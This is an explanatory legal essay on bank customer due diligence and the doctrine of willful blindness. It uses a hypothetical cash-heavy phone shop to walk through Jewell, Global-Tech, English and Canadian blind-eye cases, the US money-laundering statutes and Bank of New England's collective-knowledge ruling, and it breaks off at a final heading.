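# Willful blindness and the duty to inquire in bank customer due diligence

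## What banks must find out about their customers, and why some prefer not to know

Customer due diligence is the work a bank does to learn who its customers are, who owns any that are companies, what they want an account for, and whether they use it that way. Nearly every country requires banks to do this to guard against money laundering. Some banks would rather not know the answers, and much of the law in this area deals with the consequences for those banks.

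Suppose a man opens an account for a small shop that sells phone cases and chargers, and tells the bank to expect about $4,000 a week in cash. For five months he deposits roughly that much. Then he starts bringing in $9,000 at a time, four or five days a week. The tellers count the notes and credit the account, and nobody at the bank asks him where the money comes from.

The shopkeeper may simply be having a good year, or he may be laundering money, which means making the proceeds of crime look like lawful earnings. *History of Anti-Money Laundering Laws*, a web page of the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), divides the typical process into placement, layering and integration. If the shopkeeper's cash came from drug sales, his deposits are the placement, because they get the money into the financial system. He might then pay invoices from "suppliers" controlled by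 a friend, who might pass the money through several more accounts. This layering confuses anyone who tries to trace the money. In the final stage, integration, the money returns in a respectable form, such as a loan towards a flat.

### Why the job fell to banks

Cash is very hard to trace on the street but much easier to trace once it is in an account under somebody's name. US law started with the deposit, which the teller sees and the police do not. According to a FinCEN timeline, the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 was a response to large currency deposits of illicit profits. The Act required banks to report cash transactions over $10,000, identify the people making them and keep records. The threshold applies to a day's total, according to FinCEN's *The Bank Secrecy Act*, so two $9,000 deposits on one day would require a report, but a single one would not. In 1986 Congress made money laundering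 a federal crime and banned "structuring", the splitting of transactions to stay under the reporting threshold, which may be what the shopkeeper is doing.

A teller could comply with the 1970 rules without forming any opinion of the customer. This changed in 1992, when Congress also required banks to report suspicious activity. A bank can hardly tell whether a deposit is suspicious without some idea of what that customer's deposits should look like, so in practice the duty to report requires banks to know their customers. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 then required financial institutions to have due diligence procedures, with deeper checks for some foreign and private banking accounts.

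### The vocabulary, applied to the shop

FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026), which concerns Bank of America, sets out what customer due diligence means for a US bank. The bank must understand the nature and purpose of the relationship well enough to build a risk profile of the customer. It must then monitor the account, report suspicious transactions and, depending on the risk, keep its information up to date. The shop's profile would record that it sells phone accessories, handles $4,000 a week in cash, and pays for stock and rent. The bank could then compare the $9,000 deposits with this profile.

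The bank must also identify the shop's beneficial owner. A beneficial owner is the individual who ultimately owns or controls a customer, or on whose behalf someone makes a transaction. Suppose a company owns the shop, a second company owns the first, and the shopkeeper's brother-in-law owns the second. The brother-in-law is the beneficial owner, even though he has never visited the branch. The Basel Committee's *Anti-money laundering and counter-terrorist financing* (2026), a set of guidelines from an international committee of bank supervisors, allows a bank to ask for a written declaration of ownership but warns against relying on it alone.

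American banks will not get the help identifying their customers' owners that they had hoped for from a government database, because FinCEN permanently exempted US companies from disclosing their owners in August 2026, as Sanneh (2026) reported in *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks*. Banks must still find out who the owners are. In November, FinCEN proposed to specify what information banks must obtain about each owner, while confirming that they need not collect it again every time an existing customer opens another account, according to Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026).

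Now suppose the brother-in-law is the head of customs in another country. That makes him a politically exposed person, someone whose prominent public position gives him unusual opportunities to take bribes or steal public money. Most such people have done nothing wrong, but the bank must still apply enhanced due diligence, the deeper questions and checks used for higher-risk customers. The Basel Committee's guidelines call for it with every foreign politically exposed person, and give senior management approval as an example of an enhanced measure. A customer with no political connections can need it too, for instance one who plans to keep a large balance and regularly wire money abroad.

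Two of the deeper questions sound alike. Source of funds means where the money in a particular transaction or account came from. Tuesday's $9,000 might have come from Monday's sales, and till records could support that. Source of wealth means how a person acquired their total assets. Till records would not explain how the brother-in-law, on a civil servant's salary, had $600,000 to put into the shop.

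A red flag is a fact that makes crime more likely and calls for an explanation. The shop's account shows at least two. The shop takes in about ten times the cash that its owner forecast, and each deposit falls just short of the reporting threshold. Neither fact proves a crime. The owner might have bought the premises next door, or begun selling prepaid phone credit, which brings in a lot of cash at thin margins. A bank that asks will often hear an explanation like these, which it can then check.

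If no reasonable explanation turns up, the bank has to file a suspicious activity report, a confidential report to the authorities about a transaction it suspects. It must not tell the shopkeeper about the report. In the United States the duty covers transactions totaling $5,000 or more where the bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that something is wrong. One ground in the regulation, which closely fits the shop, is that the customer would not normally make this kind of transaction and the bank knows of no reasonable explanation after examining the available facts. Because the test includes "has reason to suspect", a bank cannot avoid the duty merely by showing that none of its staff suspected anything.

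### Why a bank might not ask

The shop now brings in around $40,000 a week, or about $2 million a year. Asking about it takes staff time and may offend the customer, who can move to another bank. A bad answer causes the bank more trouble than no answer, because a US bank generally has 30 days to file a report once it has detected the facts that may call for one, and it may have to close an account the branch valued. A branch manager's deposit target and the four hundred other alerts waiting for the analyst who would look into the shop are enough to discourage questions, even if nobody decides on a policy of ignorance.

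Supervisors expect a bank's business interests to conflict with its anti-money laundering work. The Basel Committee advises in its guidelines that the officer in charge of this work should have no business-line responsibilities, and that the bank's business interests should not interfere with it.

In October 2026 the U.S. Treasury announced more than $1.21 billion in penalties against Bank of America, the country's second-largest bank. The bank had been late in reporting over $5 billion in suspicious transactions, according to Newsroom America's *Treasury Hits Bank of America With $1.21 Billion in AML and Sanctions* (2026). Akiva, in *Major U.S. Bank Hit With $1.21 Billion In Penalties*, reported Treasury's view that the bank had put revenue first and kept compliance resources low as warning signs mounted. Investigators also found that it relied heavily on police inquiries and warnings from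 other banks to identify suspicious customers, when it should have identified them through its own systems. The bank replied that it had invested billions in compliance and was "far along" in fixing the problems. Treasury was the enforcing party in this case, which was settled. Its account supports the claim that the bank spent too little on finding out about its customers, but it is harder to tell from outside whether anyone there wanted not to find out.

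Banks also have decent reasons for not asking much. Most shopkeepers are honest, and questions burden people who have little paperwork to show. The Basel guidelines allow simplified checks where the risk is low and the law permits them, and they caution against acceptance policies so strict that they deny accounts to poor or disadvantaged people. These reasons don't explain why a bank would ask nothing when it sees red flags.

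### The ladder of mental states

How much blame a person deserves for the silence depends on their state of mind. Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* lists the four grades of fault in the Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal statutes. From worst to least bad, a person can act purposely, knowingly, recklessly or negligently, and below these is no fault at all. Purpose matters little here, because few bankers launder money as an end in itself. Willful blindness is not among the four, but courts place it just below actual knowledge and often give it the same effect.

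Imagine that one account manager looks after the shop, and that the cash really is drug money.

- Actual knowledge: the shopkeeper has told her that the cash belongs to a cousin who deals in cocaine. She keeps accepting the deposits.
- Willful blindness: nobody has told her, but she thinks it very likely that the money is criminal. She writes an email asking for the till records, deletes it, and takes the shop off the list for its annual review. If she saw the records, she reasons, she would have to do something.
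- Recklessness: she recognises a serious risk that the money is dirty, though she would not call it probable. The quarter ends in two weeks and she lets the deposits continue. She does nothing to keep the truth away from her; she just goes ahead.
- Negligence: the thought never occurs to her. A monthly report in her inbox shows the deposits at ten times the forecast, and a reasonably careful account manager would have opened it.
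- No fault: she asked in the second week. The shopkeeper brought invoices and a lease for new premises, she checked them with the landlord and a supplier, and the landlord and the supplier were both in on it. The bank has handled drug money and she has done her job properly.

The US Supreme Court made most of these distinctions in *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a patent case quoted in the patent-law blog post *SCOTUS* (2011). A willfully blind person takes "deliberate actions to avoid confirming a high probability of wrongdoing", while a reckless person merely knows of a substantial and unjustified risk. A negligent person should have known of such a risk but did not. Willful blindness therefore requires a stronger belief than recklessness, as well as an act of avoidance, such as the deleted email and the edited list in the account manager's case.

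That difference can decide a criminal trial where the offence requires knowledge, but it matters much less when a regulator seeks a fine. In a footnote to the Bank of America order, FinCEN explains that a civil violation of the Bank Secrecy Act is "willful" if the bank acted with either reckless disregard or willful blindness, and that the government need not prove a bad motive or any awareness of breaking the law. Reckless disregard is also somewhat wider than the recklessness on the list above, because it covers an obvious risk even if the person says she never noticed it. A headline that calls a bank's violation "willful" therefore need not mean that anyone there knew about a crime. Bank of America admitted willfulness only in this civil sense.

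### Who sets the rules and who enforces them

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the ministers of its member governments set up in 1989, writes the international standard. FATF (2012), in the introduction to its *Recommendations*, dates the first version to 1990, when the concern was drug money. The task force broadened the text in 1996, extended it to terrorist financing in 2001, and counts more than 180 countries as having endorsed it. FATF (2026) reported that members updated the recommendation on sanctions in June 2026 so that it would not obstruct humanitarian aid. The task force has no power over the shop's bank. Governments turn the recommendations into national law, and evaluators assess how well each country has done so.

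In the United States, FinCEN has overall authority for enforcing the Bank Secrecy Act. It receives suspicious activity reports and can impose civil penalties. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), also part of the Treasury, sends examiners into national banks, and one of them might pull the shop's file and ask why it contains no questions. The OCC holds some of its authority by delegation from FinCEN and some under separate banking law, and the two agencies often act on the same failings. In December 2024 the OCC (2024) issued a cease-and-desist order against Bank of America, in part because the bank had not corrected a known deficiency in its customer due diligence. In 2026 FinCEN imposed a penalty of $1.2 billion and the OCC one of $750 million. MLex's *Bank of America fined $1.2bn for anti-money laundering, sanctions failures* reported that FinCEN credited the OCC's penalty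 against its own, which made the total $1.2 billion.

A bank's neglect of one shop would probably not lead to anything like this, and may become even less likely to do so. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) describes proposals by the US banking agencies to focus enforcement on "significant or systemic" failures and give less attention to isolated or technical ones.

In the United Kingdom, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises banks' controls against money laundering. It can fine a bank and, unlike FinCEN, bring a criminal prosecution.

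### Three ways in which not asking fails to protect the bank

The account manager who deletes her email hopes that ignorance will protect her and her employer, but the law can still hold either of them liable in three ways.

If a banker believed it highly probable that a customer's cash came from crime and took deliberate steps to avoid learning the truth, a jury can find that she "knew". The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) describes *Global-Tech* as the first case in which the Supreme Court held that willful blindness can stand in for actual knowledge, potentially in every federal crime that requires it. The *Model Penal Code* reaches a similar result with different wording. It treats awareness of a high probability that a fact exists as knowledge, unless the person actually believes that it does not exist.

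The law may also consider what the bank knows as an organization. Suppose the clerk who opened the account knows about the $4,000 forecast, the teller knows about the $9,000 deposits, and someone in the legal department has a police letter about the brother-in-law. Under the doctrine of collective knowledge, which not all courts accept, the bank knows everything its employees know between them, so it cannot defend itself by arguing that no single employee knew all three facts.

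The last route is a breach of the duty to inquire. A bank breaches this duty by not asking, whether or not a crime took place or anyone knew of one. Even if the shopkeeper's cash came from an honest trade in phone credit, the bank would still have failed to understand what the account was for. Bank of America's admissions in 2026 were of this kind and did not amount to admitting money laundering. The bank admitted that it had not maintained an adequate compliance program, done due diligence on the accounts of foreign banks, or filed the reports it owed.

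## When avoiding knowledge counts as knowledge

Suppose the shop's cash turns out to be drug money, and prosecutors charge the account manager who deleted her email asking for the till records. They have to prove that she knew the money came from crime, and she can truthfully say that nobody told her. American courts developed their response to this defense mostly in drug cases, the most influential of which concerned a man who drove a stranger's car home from Mexico.

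### United States v. Jewell

Judge Browning set out the facts of *United States v. Jewell* (1976) for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In a Tijuana bar, a man who called himself Ray offered to sell Jewell and a friend marijuana. When they declined, he offered them $100 to drive a car to Los Angeles. The friend refused because, he testified, "It didn't sound right to me." Jewell took the job. The car had 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment between the trunk and the rear seat.

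Jewell told a drug agent he had thought there was probably something illegal in the car. He had looked in the glove box, under the front seat and in the trunk, found nothing, and assumed the people at the border would find nothing either. At trial he said he had seen "a void" in the trunk but hadn't known what it was; he had not investigated it.

The statute punished only people who acted "knowingly or intentionally". The trial judge thought the jury might believe Jewell and conclude that he didn't know about the marijuana because he didn't want to know. So the judge told the jurors they could convict even if Jewell was unaware of the drugs, provided that his ignorance was "solely and entirely" the result of "a conscious purpose to avoid learning the truth", and they convicted him.

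Nine of the thirteen appeal judges upheld the conviction, for two main reasons. The first was that deliberate ignorance is as culpable as knowledge. The second was that people ordinarily say they "know" things they are less than certain of, so someone who is aware of a high probability that something is true can already count as knowing it. These reasons are in tension, since the first treats willful blindness as an equally culpable substitute for knowledge and the second treats it as a kind of knowledge. The majority also worried that drug traffickers would exploit deliberate ignorance if it were a defense.

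Anthony Kennedy, who later joined the Supreme Court, dissented with three colleagues. He thought the instruction should have required jurors to find that Jewell was aware of a high probability that the car held drugs. He gave the example of a child whose mother hands him a gift-wrapped package in Mexico. The child may decide to take it home without learning what is inside, but he is innocent unless he thinks it very likely that the package contains drugs. Kennedy also wanted the jurors told to acquit if Jewell actually believed the car contained no drugs. Otherwise, they might convict him because a reasonable man would have searched it more thoroughly. Finally, he objected that the instruction allowed the conviction of someone who was truly ignorant.

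The majority conceded that a better instruction would have mentioned both the high probability and the honest belief, but thought the wording implied them. The two sides also agreed that suspicion followed by a mere failure to inquire was not enough, which matters a great deal to banks.

After the case, the doctrine became common in drug prosecutions (O'Toole, 2011). O'Toole finds some sense in this, because people in inherently illegal trades have strong incentives to avoid knowledge that could convict them. Banking is a legal trade, and bankers ask nothing about most deposits, so a banker's silence about one deposit is much weaker evidence of deliberate avoidance than Jewell's failure to investigate a hole in the trunk.

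### How strong the belief must be

Kennedy took his first two corrections from section 2.02(7) of the Model Penal Code, which treats awareness of a high probability that a fact exists as knowledge of it, unless the person actually believes it does not exist. The Code sets no percentage, but "high probability" clearly means more than a suspicion. The test depends on what the defendant thought, regardless of what a sensible person in her position would have thought.

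The provision applies only to existing facts. In a comment that the Ninth Circuit quoted, the drafters explained that they did not mean it to cover the results of a defendant's conduct, which are still in the future when the defendant acts. The provision can therefore apply to where the shopkeeper got last week's cash, but not to what he might do with a loan next year.

Section 2.02(7) does not require avoidance. An account manager who thinks it highly probable that the cash is criminal, and carries on, "knows" under the Code even if he has not avoided finding out more. But the Code is narrower than the older English doctrine in another respect. Rollin Perkins, a criminal law scholar whom Kennedy cited, complained that the Code does not cover someone who has reason to think that goods may be stolen, forms no belief either way, and deliberately avoids finding out.

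The Code is only a template, and federal courts have combined its high-probability rule with the requirement of avoidance from Jewell. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, includes both. Jurors must find that the defendant was aware of a high probability of the fact and that she "deliberately avoided learning the truth". They may not find knowledge if she actually believed otherwise, or if she was "simply negligent, careless, or foolish". Kennedy was outvoted in Jewell, but the instruction now tells juries most of what he wanted that jury to hear.

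### Global-Tech v. SEB

The Supreme Court settled on its own two-part test in a patent dispute over deep fryers. SEB, a French company, had patented a fryer whose outside stays cool. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought one in Hong Kong, where SEB's fryers carried no US patent markings, and copied everything except the cosmetic features. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check whether its design infringed any patents, without telling him that the design was copied. The lawyer failed to find SEB's patent, and Pentalpha began selling fryers to American retailers.

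In *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S. A.* (2011), Justice Samuel Alito wrote for eight of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices that Pentalpha was liable for its customers' infringement only if it knew that their sales infringed a patent. Willful blindness could count as that knowledge if the defendant personally believed the fact was highly probable and took deliberate actions to avoid learning of it.

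The lower court had applied a weaker test, under which it was enough that Pentalpha had been deliberately indifferent to a known risk that SEB held a patent. Alito found two mistakes in this test. A "known risk" may be much less than a high probability, and a person can be indifferent without making any "active efforts" to stay ignorant. Both mistakes would have brought willful blindness close to recklessness.

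Pentalpha lost anyway. Its president, John Sham, was a named inventor on many US patents and knew that goods made for foreign markets usually lack US markings. The Court could think of no reason for withholding information from the lawyer except to "manufacture a claim of plausible deniability".

Alito found support in an old banking case, *Spurr v. United States* (1899). The statute in that case punished bank officers who "willfully" certified checks for customers without enough money to cover them, and the Court had said that an officer acts willfully if he purposely keeps himself ignorant of whether the money is there. Kennedy, dissenting again thirty-five years after *Jewell*, read *Spurr* as allowing a jury to infer a wrongful intention from the circumstances, but not as allowing willful blindness to replace knowledge.

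He also pointed out that a person can see a high probability that something is true and still conclude that it isn't. An account manager might think that most shops with deposits like these are laundering money, yet trust this shopkeeper because she has known him for ten years. The Model Penal Code and the Ninth Circuit's instruction protect her if she really does trust him. The Supreme Court's two conditions contain no such exception, although the word "believe" in the first may provide some of the same protection.

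### Is not asking a deliberate action?

Bankers who avoid learning about a customer usually just don't ask. Few delete incriminating emails or mislead their own lawyers, so it matters a lot whether not asking can satisfy the second condition.

*The New Willful Blindness Doctrine After Global-Tech* (Law Journal Newsletters, 2012) interprets the doctrine strictly. "Mere indifference" is not enough, and the defendant must have made active efforts to remain ignorant. On this view, a banker who thinks "better not ask" and returns to her other work is not willfully blind, because she has made no such effort.

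The decision leaves room for a broader reading. The U.S. Supreme Court found Sham's silence towards his lawyer most telling, and that silence was an omission, although it spoiled a search he had commissioned. In a footnote, Alito also listed the appeals courts' formulas, all of which he thought agreed on his two conditions. One of them, from the Eighth Circuit, covers a defendant who had notice that crime was particularly likely and "intentionally failed to investigate". Alito's apparent approval of this formula suggests that he did not mean to exclude intentional failures to investigate.

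An opinion in *United States v. Fofanah*, a 2014 case from the federal appeals court in New York, supports the broader reading. Under this opinion, a jury can find that a defendant consciously chose ignorance without finding that he took affirmative steps to avoid the truth. The government must still show he was aware that he lacked the crucial facts even though crime appeared highly probable. Showing that he didn't try hard enough to find out, or that his circumstances should have alerted him, is not enough.

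This is little authority for such an important question, and a banker's lawyer could still argue for the strict reading. But people need to make an effort to stay ignorant only when they would otherwise probably learn the truth. A banker with an unopened report on their computer can avoid the truth by doing nothing, so a rule that required effort would, oddly, give the most protection to people who can most easily stay ignorant.

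The best argument for the strict reading is that a failure to ask is hard to prove deliberate. A deleted email shows that somebody made a decision, but a person may fail to ask a question because they decided not to, were busy or were slow to see the need. If jurors may convict on the unasked question alone, they may punish negligence while believing that they are punishing a choice. The *Fofanah* opinion guards against this in principle by requiring a conscious choice, but a jury must still find evidence of that choice.

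### The English and Canadian tests

English judges call the same idea "blind-eye knowledge". The leading case, the House of Lords' *Manifest Shipping Company Ltd v Uni-Polaris Shipping Company Ltd* (2001), began with a fire in the engine room of a cargo ship, the *Star Sea*. The insurers refused to pay, arguing that the owners had sent an unseaworthy ship to sea and had turned a blind eye to two defects, an incompetent master and faulty dampers.

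Lord Clyde held that a person with blind-eye knowledge must at least suspect a truth that he does not want to know and refuses to investigate. The insurers lost because the trial judge had not found that the owners suspected either defect. Lord Scott's speech, quoted in the case summary *Manifest Shipping Co Ltd v Uni-Polaris Shipping Co Ltd and Others*, traces the name to Admiral Nelson, who put his telescope to his blind eye at Copenhagen to avoid seeing what he knew he would see. Under Lord Scott's test, it is enough to suspect something and decide "to refrain from taking any step" to confirm it, even without an active step like Nelson's.

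The Canadian rule comes from a rape case, the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Sansregret* (1985). A man broke into his former girlfriend's home at night with a butcher knife, and she agreed to sex out of fear. He knew she had complained to the police after a similar incident. The trial court acquitted him because he honestly believed she consented, but the Manitoba Court of Appeal convicted him and the Supreme Court upheld the conviction. The Court distinguished wilful blindness from recklessness, where the fault lies in seeing a risk and going ahead. The fault in wilful blindness is deliberately failing to inquire when one knows there is reason to.

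The court also held that a person cannot preserve an honest belief by deliberately avoiding facts that might disprove it. This is stricter than the Model Penal Code, which protects any actual belief. The account manager who trusts her old acquaintance the shopkeeper would be safe under the Code, but in Canada she might not be if she has kept that trust by refusing to look at his records.

Canadian judges have since made clear that the person must decide not to ask. In *R. v. Briscoe* (2010), the accused had stood by during a rape and murder, and told the police that he had not wanted to know what the others planned. According to Law Times, the Supreme Court upheld an order for a new trial because the trial judge had failed to consider wilful blindness. According to case law quoted by O'Connell (2017) in *Sentencing*, wilful blindness involves "an actual process of suppressing suspicion",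 and a failure to inquire is not enough. In *R. v. Williams* (2026), a case about cocaine in a tote bin, the Territorial Court of Yukon included motive in the test. The accused must have a strong suspicion and choose not to inquire because she wants to be able to deny the truth.

A commercial case shows that wilful blindness can take little more than a decision not to ask. A trial judge found that a Mr. Fung knew some Apple products were probably stolen or obtained by fraud and "made a deliberate choice not to investigate". According to LexBlog, the appeal court corrected the judge for describing the test in objective terms but upheld the finding of wilful blindness, because Fung himself knew enough that he needed to ask.

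In both countries, a conscious decision not to ask is enough to count as knowledge. English judges have also described the suspicion in milder terms than "high probability", although they insist that it be about something specific.

### The bank officer and the money laundering statutes

Two federal statutes, 18 U.S.C. 1956 and 1957, make money laundering a crime. A person violates section 1956 by conducting a financial transaction with criminal proceeds if she knows that the money comes from some kind of felony and meets a further condition, such as knowing that the transaction is meant to hide the money's source or avoid a reporting requirement. Section 1957 covers anyone who knowingly carries out a transaction of more than $10,000 in criminal property through a financial institution, even if nobody is trying to hide anything. Under both, the defendant must know that the money is criminal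 but need not know which crime produced it, much as Jewell could be guilty without knowing which drug he was carrying.

The shop's $9,000 deposits are too small for section 1957 to apply. Suppose instead that, after the deposits have built up, the shopkeeper asks to wire $60,000 to a supplier abroad. The account manager has to approve the transfer, and the money came from drug sales.

**She suspects nothing.** She approves the wire without having opened the monthly report on the account. However careless she was, she has committed neither crime. The jury may find it hard to believe that she noticed nothing when deposits reached ten times the forecast, and it may decide that she is lying. But it can convict her only for what she actually believed, not for what she should have believed.

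**She suspects, and she doesn't ask.** The result depends on how strongly she suspects and why she keeps quiet. If the shop only strikes her as odd, the prosecution fails at the first condition. If she thinks it highly probable that the money is criminal but approves the wire because she is busy, she is reckless. That isn't enough under the Supreme Court's test, though she would count as knowing under the Model Penal Code. The case is hardest if she thinks the money is very probably criminal, considers asking for the supplier's invoice, and decides that she would rather not see it. The reasoning in *Fofanah* would allow a conviction, but a court that required active efforts to avoid knowledge would acquit her.

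Prosecutors would find section 1957 easier to use here, because they need to show willful blindness to only one fact, the criminal origin of the money. Under the concealment branch of section 1956, they would also have to show that she knew, or blinded herself to, the purpose of the wire. Someone can be nearly certain that money came from a crime and still suppose that the customer is using it to pay for phone cases.

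**She suspects, and she tells her colleagues not to ask.** She writes to the branch: "No questions to the phone shop before the end of the quarter, please." This is a deliberate action on any reading of the test. It doesn't prove she believed the money was criminal, since she might only want to stop the tellers from annoying a good customer. But people seldom forbid a question if they expect an innocent answer, and if she sent no such message about any other shop, the jury has a good reason to infer that she believed the money was criminal.

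The prosecution may not need the doctrine in this last case. Even Kennedy accepted in his U.S. Supreme Court dissent that attempts to eliminate evidence of knowledge can justify inferring that the person knew. Her colleagues' guilt depends on their own beliefs, and the bank's liability depends on further rules about when an organization counts as knowing something. A regulator seeking a civil penalty from the bank can also rely on reckless disregard.

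### Is the blind person as guilty as the one who knows?

If a court finds the account manager willfully blind, it can convict her as if the shopkeeper had confessed to her. Courts usually justify this by saying that someone who is willfully blind is as culpable as someone who knows, as in *Jewell* and *Global-Tech*.

A second banker, at another branch, has a customer just like hers, except that this one has told him the cash comes from cocaine. Both bankers approve the same wires to meet the same deposit targets, with the same benefit to drug dealers. She is nearly certain of the source, and would be as certain as he is if she had not arranged to stay ignorant. It is hard to see why this arrangement should reduce her punishment, since it suggests that she thought more carefully than he did about her own legal position.

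Simons (2022) argues that, in the Code's terms, willful blindness is recklessness plus a culpable motive. If that is right, she is as culpable as her colleague only if her bad motive makes up for her weaker belief. The motive has little to make up for if she is 95 percent sure, but if she is 60 percent sure, she can say there was a 40 percent chance she was serving an honest trader, which her colleague cannot say. Neither figure comes from the law, but they show why the strength of the belief matters so much. The English scholar Glanville Williams wanted courts to find wilful blindness only where they could almost say that the defendant actually knew, and both American decisions quoted him with approval. Within that limit, the claim of equal culpability is quite convincing, but it becomes less so as courts extend the doctrine towards ordinary suspicion.

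Account managers also have different motives for avoiding knowledge. One avoids the till records because she would have to close the account if she learned the truth, and she can't face doing it. Another would go on approving wires whatever the records showed, and only wants to be able to deny having seen them. The American test treats the two managers alike, although the second seems as bad as the colleague who knows, and the first acts out of cowardice and arguably deserves less blame.

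Kennedy thought it was not obvious whether willful blindness is as culpable as knowledge. He compared a lawyer who knowingly has a client lie under oath with one who avoids learning that his client, a criminal defendant, is lying when he testifies that he was not the shooter. Citing Deborah Hellman's article "Willfully Blind for Good Reason" (2009) and David Luban's "Contrived Ignorance" (1999), he suggested that culpability might depend on a person's reasons for remaining blind. The second lawyer could have a respectable reason, because the accused is entitled to a defense and a lawyer who pressed every client for the full truth might find it much harder to provide one.

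Bankers sometimes have good reasons not to ask, too. An analyst who has already reported the shop to the authorities might think it highly probable that the cash is criminal and deliberately avoid questioning the shopkeeper, because the question could alert him to the report. It would be absurd to call her as culpable as an accomplice. But few other bankers can rely on this example, because their job includes asking questions, whereas the lawyer's role gives him a reason not to. If a person's reasons for staying blind affect her guilt, then wanting to keep a profitable account makes her more culpable.

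Kennedy's other objection applies even if the two bankers are equally culpable. Congress wrote "knowing" into the statute, and he argued that judges may not replace it with a different state of mind because they find it equally bad. He cited Husak and Callender's 1994 article on willful ignorance, whose title connects the "equal culpability" thesis with the principle of legality, roughly that people should be punished only for what the law has defined as a crime. He also thought the doctrine unnecessary, because knowledge doesn't require certainty and a jury can often infer from the evidence that the defendant knew.

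The Ninth Circuit majority had already answered this last point. It argued that many drug couriers can truthfully say they have no positive knowledge of what they are carrying, so if the law required positive knowledge, a jury could convict them only by misjudging their honesty or ignoring the law. But this reply assumes a strict sense of "knowledge" that Kennedy did not accept, and he agreed that a properly instructed jury had enough evidence to convict Jewell. The disagreement affects fewer defendants than the opinions might suggest. It matters most for a defendant who thinks a crime highly probable but has not quite concluded that it is happening, and in her case the objection from legality is a serious one.

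### Why suspicion has to come first

Merely failing to look is not enough under any of these tests. In *The Gloria*, an English shipping case of 1935, Mr Justice Branson said that an owner may count as knowing his ship is unseaworthy if he has reason to believe it is and deliberately refrains from an examination that would confirm it, but not if he merely fails to take precautions against the possibility.

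The English Court of Appeal applied the same distinction to a bank in 2021. The collapsed Stanford International Bank, which had been at the center of a Ponzi fraud, argued that HSBC had dishonestly assisted the fraud while handling its accounts. Stanford could not name any HSBC employee who had been dishonest, or who had suspected the fraud and consciously decided not to ask about it. The court considered the claim an allegation of "gross neglect on a grand scale", in a judgment quoted in Gatehouse Chambers' *Corporate dishonesty*. Calling that dishonesty would allow blind-eye knowledge to rest on a decision not to follow up a vague or speculative suspicion. The claim would have been different if it had centered on an employee who suspected the fraud. *Bank Liable due to Employee's Knowledge* (Friedman and Zighed, 2005) reports that in 2005 the same court held the Bank of India liable for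 fraudulent trading because of what one senior employee knew.

Willful blindness therefore creates no general duty to investigate customers. It also gives a bank a reason to avoid becoming suspicious. If nobody compares the shop's deposits with its forecast, nobody will come to think it highly probable that the cash is criminal, so nobody will have a belief to avoid confirming. To cover that bank, the law must impose a duty to ask before anyone becomes suspicious.

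## How a bank as an organization is held to know

At the phone shop's bank, the clerk has the forecast, the teller sees the deposits and a lawyer at head office has the police letter. Together these facts would alarm anyone, but nobody at the bank has all three. The teller has never seen the forecast and the lawyer has never heard of the shop, so none of them has much reason to worry.

A prosecutor can't rely on willful blindness here, because nobody at the bank thinks it highly probable that the cash is criminal. The ordinary American rule for companies, *respondeat superior*, doesn't help either. It makes a company responsible for crimes that its employees commit within the scope of their jobs and at least partly for its benefit. Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael (2026) point out in *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* that the government must then prove that at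 least one employee had the guilty state of mind. In their example, an employee certifies to a government agency that her company has no conflict of interest, while a colleague who knows of a conflict is unaware of the certification. Neither employee has knowingly made a false statement, although the company has made one.

The doctrine of collective knowledge is an attempt to fill this gap, and the decision that made it famous concerned a bank.

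### United States v. Bank of New England

James McDonough was a regular customer at the Bank of New England's Prudential branch, where he withdrew large amounts of cash from corporate accounts several times a month. According to the First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), 31 times between May 1983 and July 1984 he made out two to four checks to cash, each for $5,000 to $9,000, and handed them together to one teller, who gave him more than $10,000 in a single bundle. The bank had 15 days to report any cash transaction over $10,000, but it reported none of these withdrawals until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena.

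The bank argued that the rules gave no fair warning that several small checks could add up to one reportable transaction. The court rejected this argument because the regulations defined a transaction as a physical transfer of currency from one person to another, and the teller had made one transfer each time, however many checks McDonough used.

It was harder to decide whether the bank had failed to report "willfully". In a criminal case, this meant the bank knew about the reporting requirement and specifically intended to break the law. Prosecutors had also charged McDonough and two former head tellers, Carol Orlandella and Patricia Murphy. All three were acquitted, but the bank was convicted of 31 felonies.

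The trial judge had told the jury it could find that the bank knew about the requirement if any employee had learned of it on the job, or if several employees each understood part of it and together understood all of it. If Employee A knew one facet, B another and C a third, she said, "the bank knows them all."

She also told the jurors they could find that the bank had acted willfully if an employee had willfully failed to file a report, or if the failure resulted from "flagrant organizational indifference". To judge indifference, they were to consider what the bank had done to teach its staff the law, check that staff followed it, respond to warnings and carry out its own policies.

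The bank objected that these instructions would let a jury convict it for negligently maintaining a poor communications network. The appeal court replied that the instruction on collective knowledge was "not only proper but necessary", because large companies divide knowledge as they divide work. It relied on earlier cases, several about trucking companies that had disregarded safety regulations.

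The jurors in this case did not have to combine facts about the customer, because the teller saw all the checks and handed over all the cash. The "facets" in the jury instruction were parts of a legal rule. The decision is therefore weaker authority than its reputation suggests for combining the phone shop's forecast, its deposits and the police letter, although the court's reasoning was broad enough to cover them.

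The evidence against the bank was strong. In May 1983 all branch managers and head tellers had received a memo requiring them to report a customer's transactions if they totaled more than $10,000 in a day. The branch manual contained a similar instruction, and an auditor had discussed the duty with both head tellers. Simona Wong, a former teller, testified that Murphy knew McDonough's withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to file a report because McDonough was "a good customer". Employees speculated that he was a bookie and suspected he was trying to avoid the reports. After an internal investigation, the bank itself concluded that anyone managing the branch must have known "something strange was going on".

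The court also let the jury treat the bank's later behavior as evidence of its earlier attitude. On August 7, 1984, law enforcement officers told the bank that McDonough's withdrawals were reportable. The bank still had about a week to report the last one, made on July 31, but it didn't. Given how much the staff suspected and how often the bank had told them the rule, the jury could find flagrant indifference in their failure to "at least, inquire" whether the withdrawals were reportable.

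### Innocent fragments or willful blindness?

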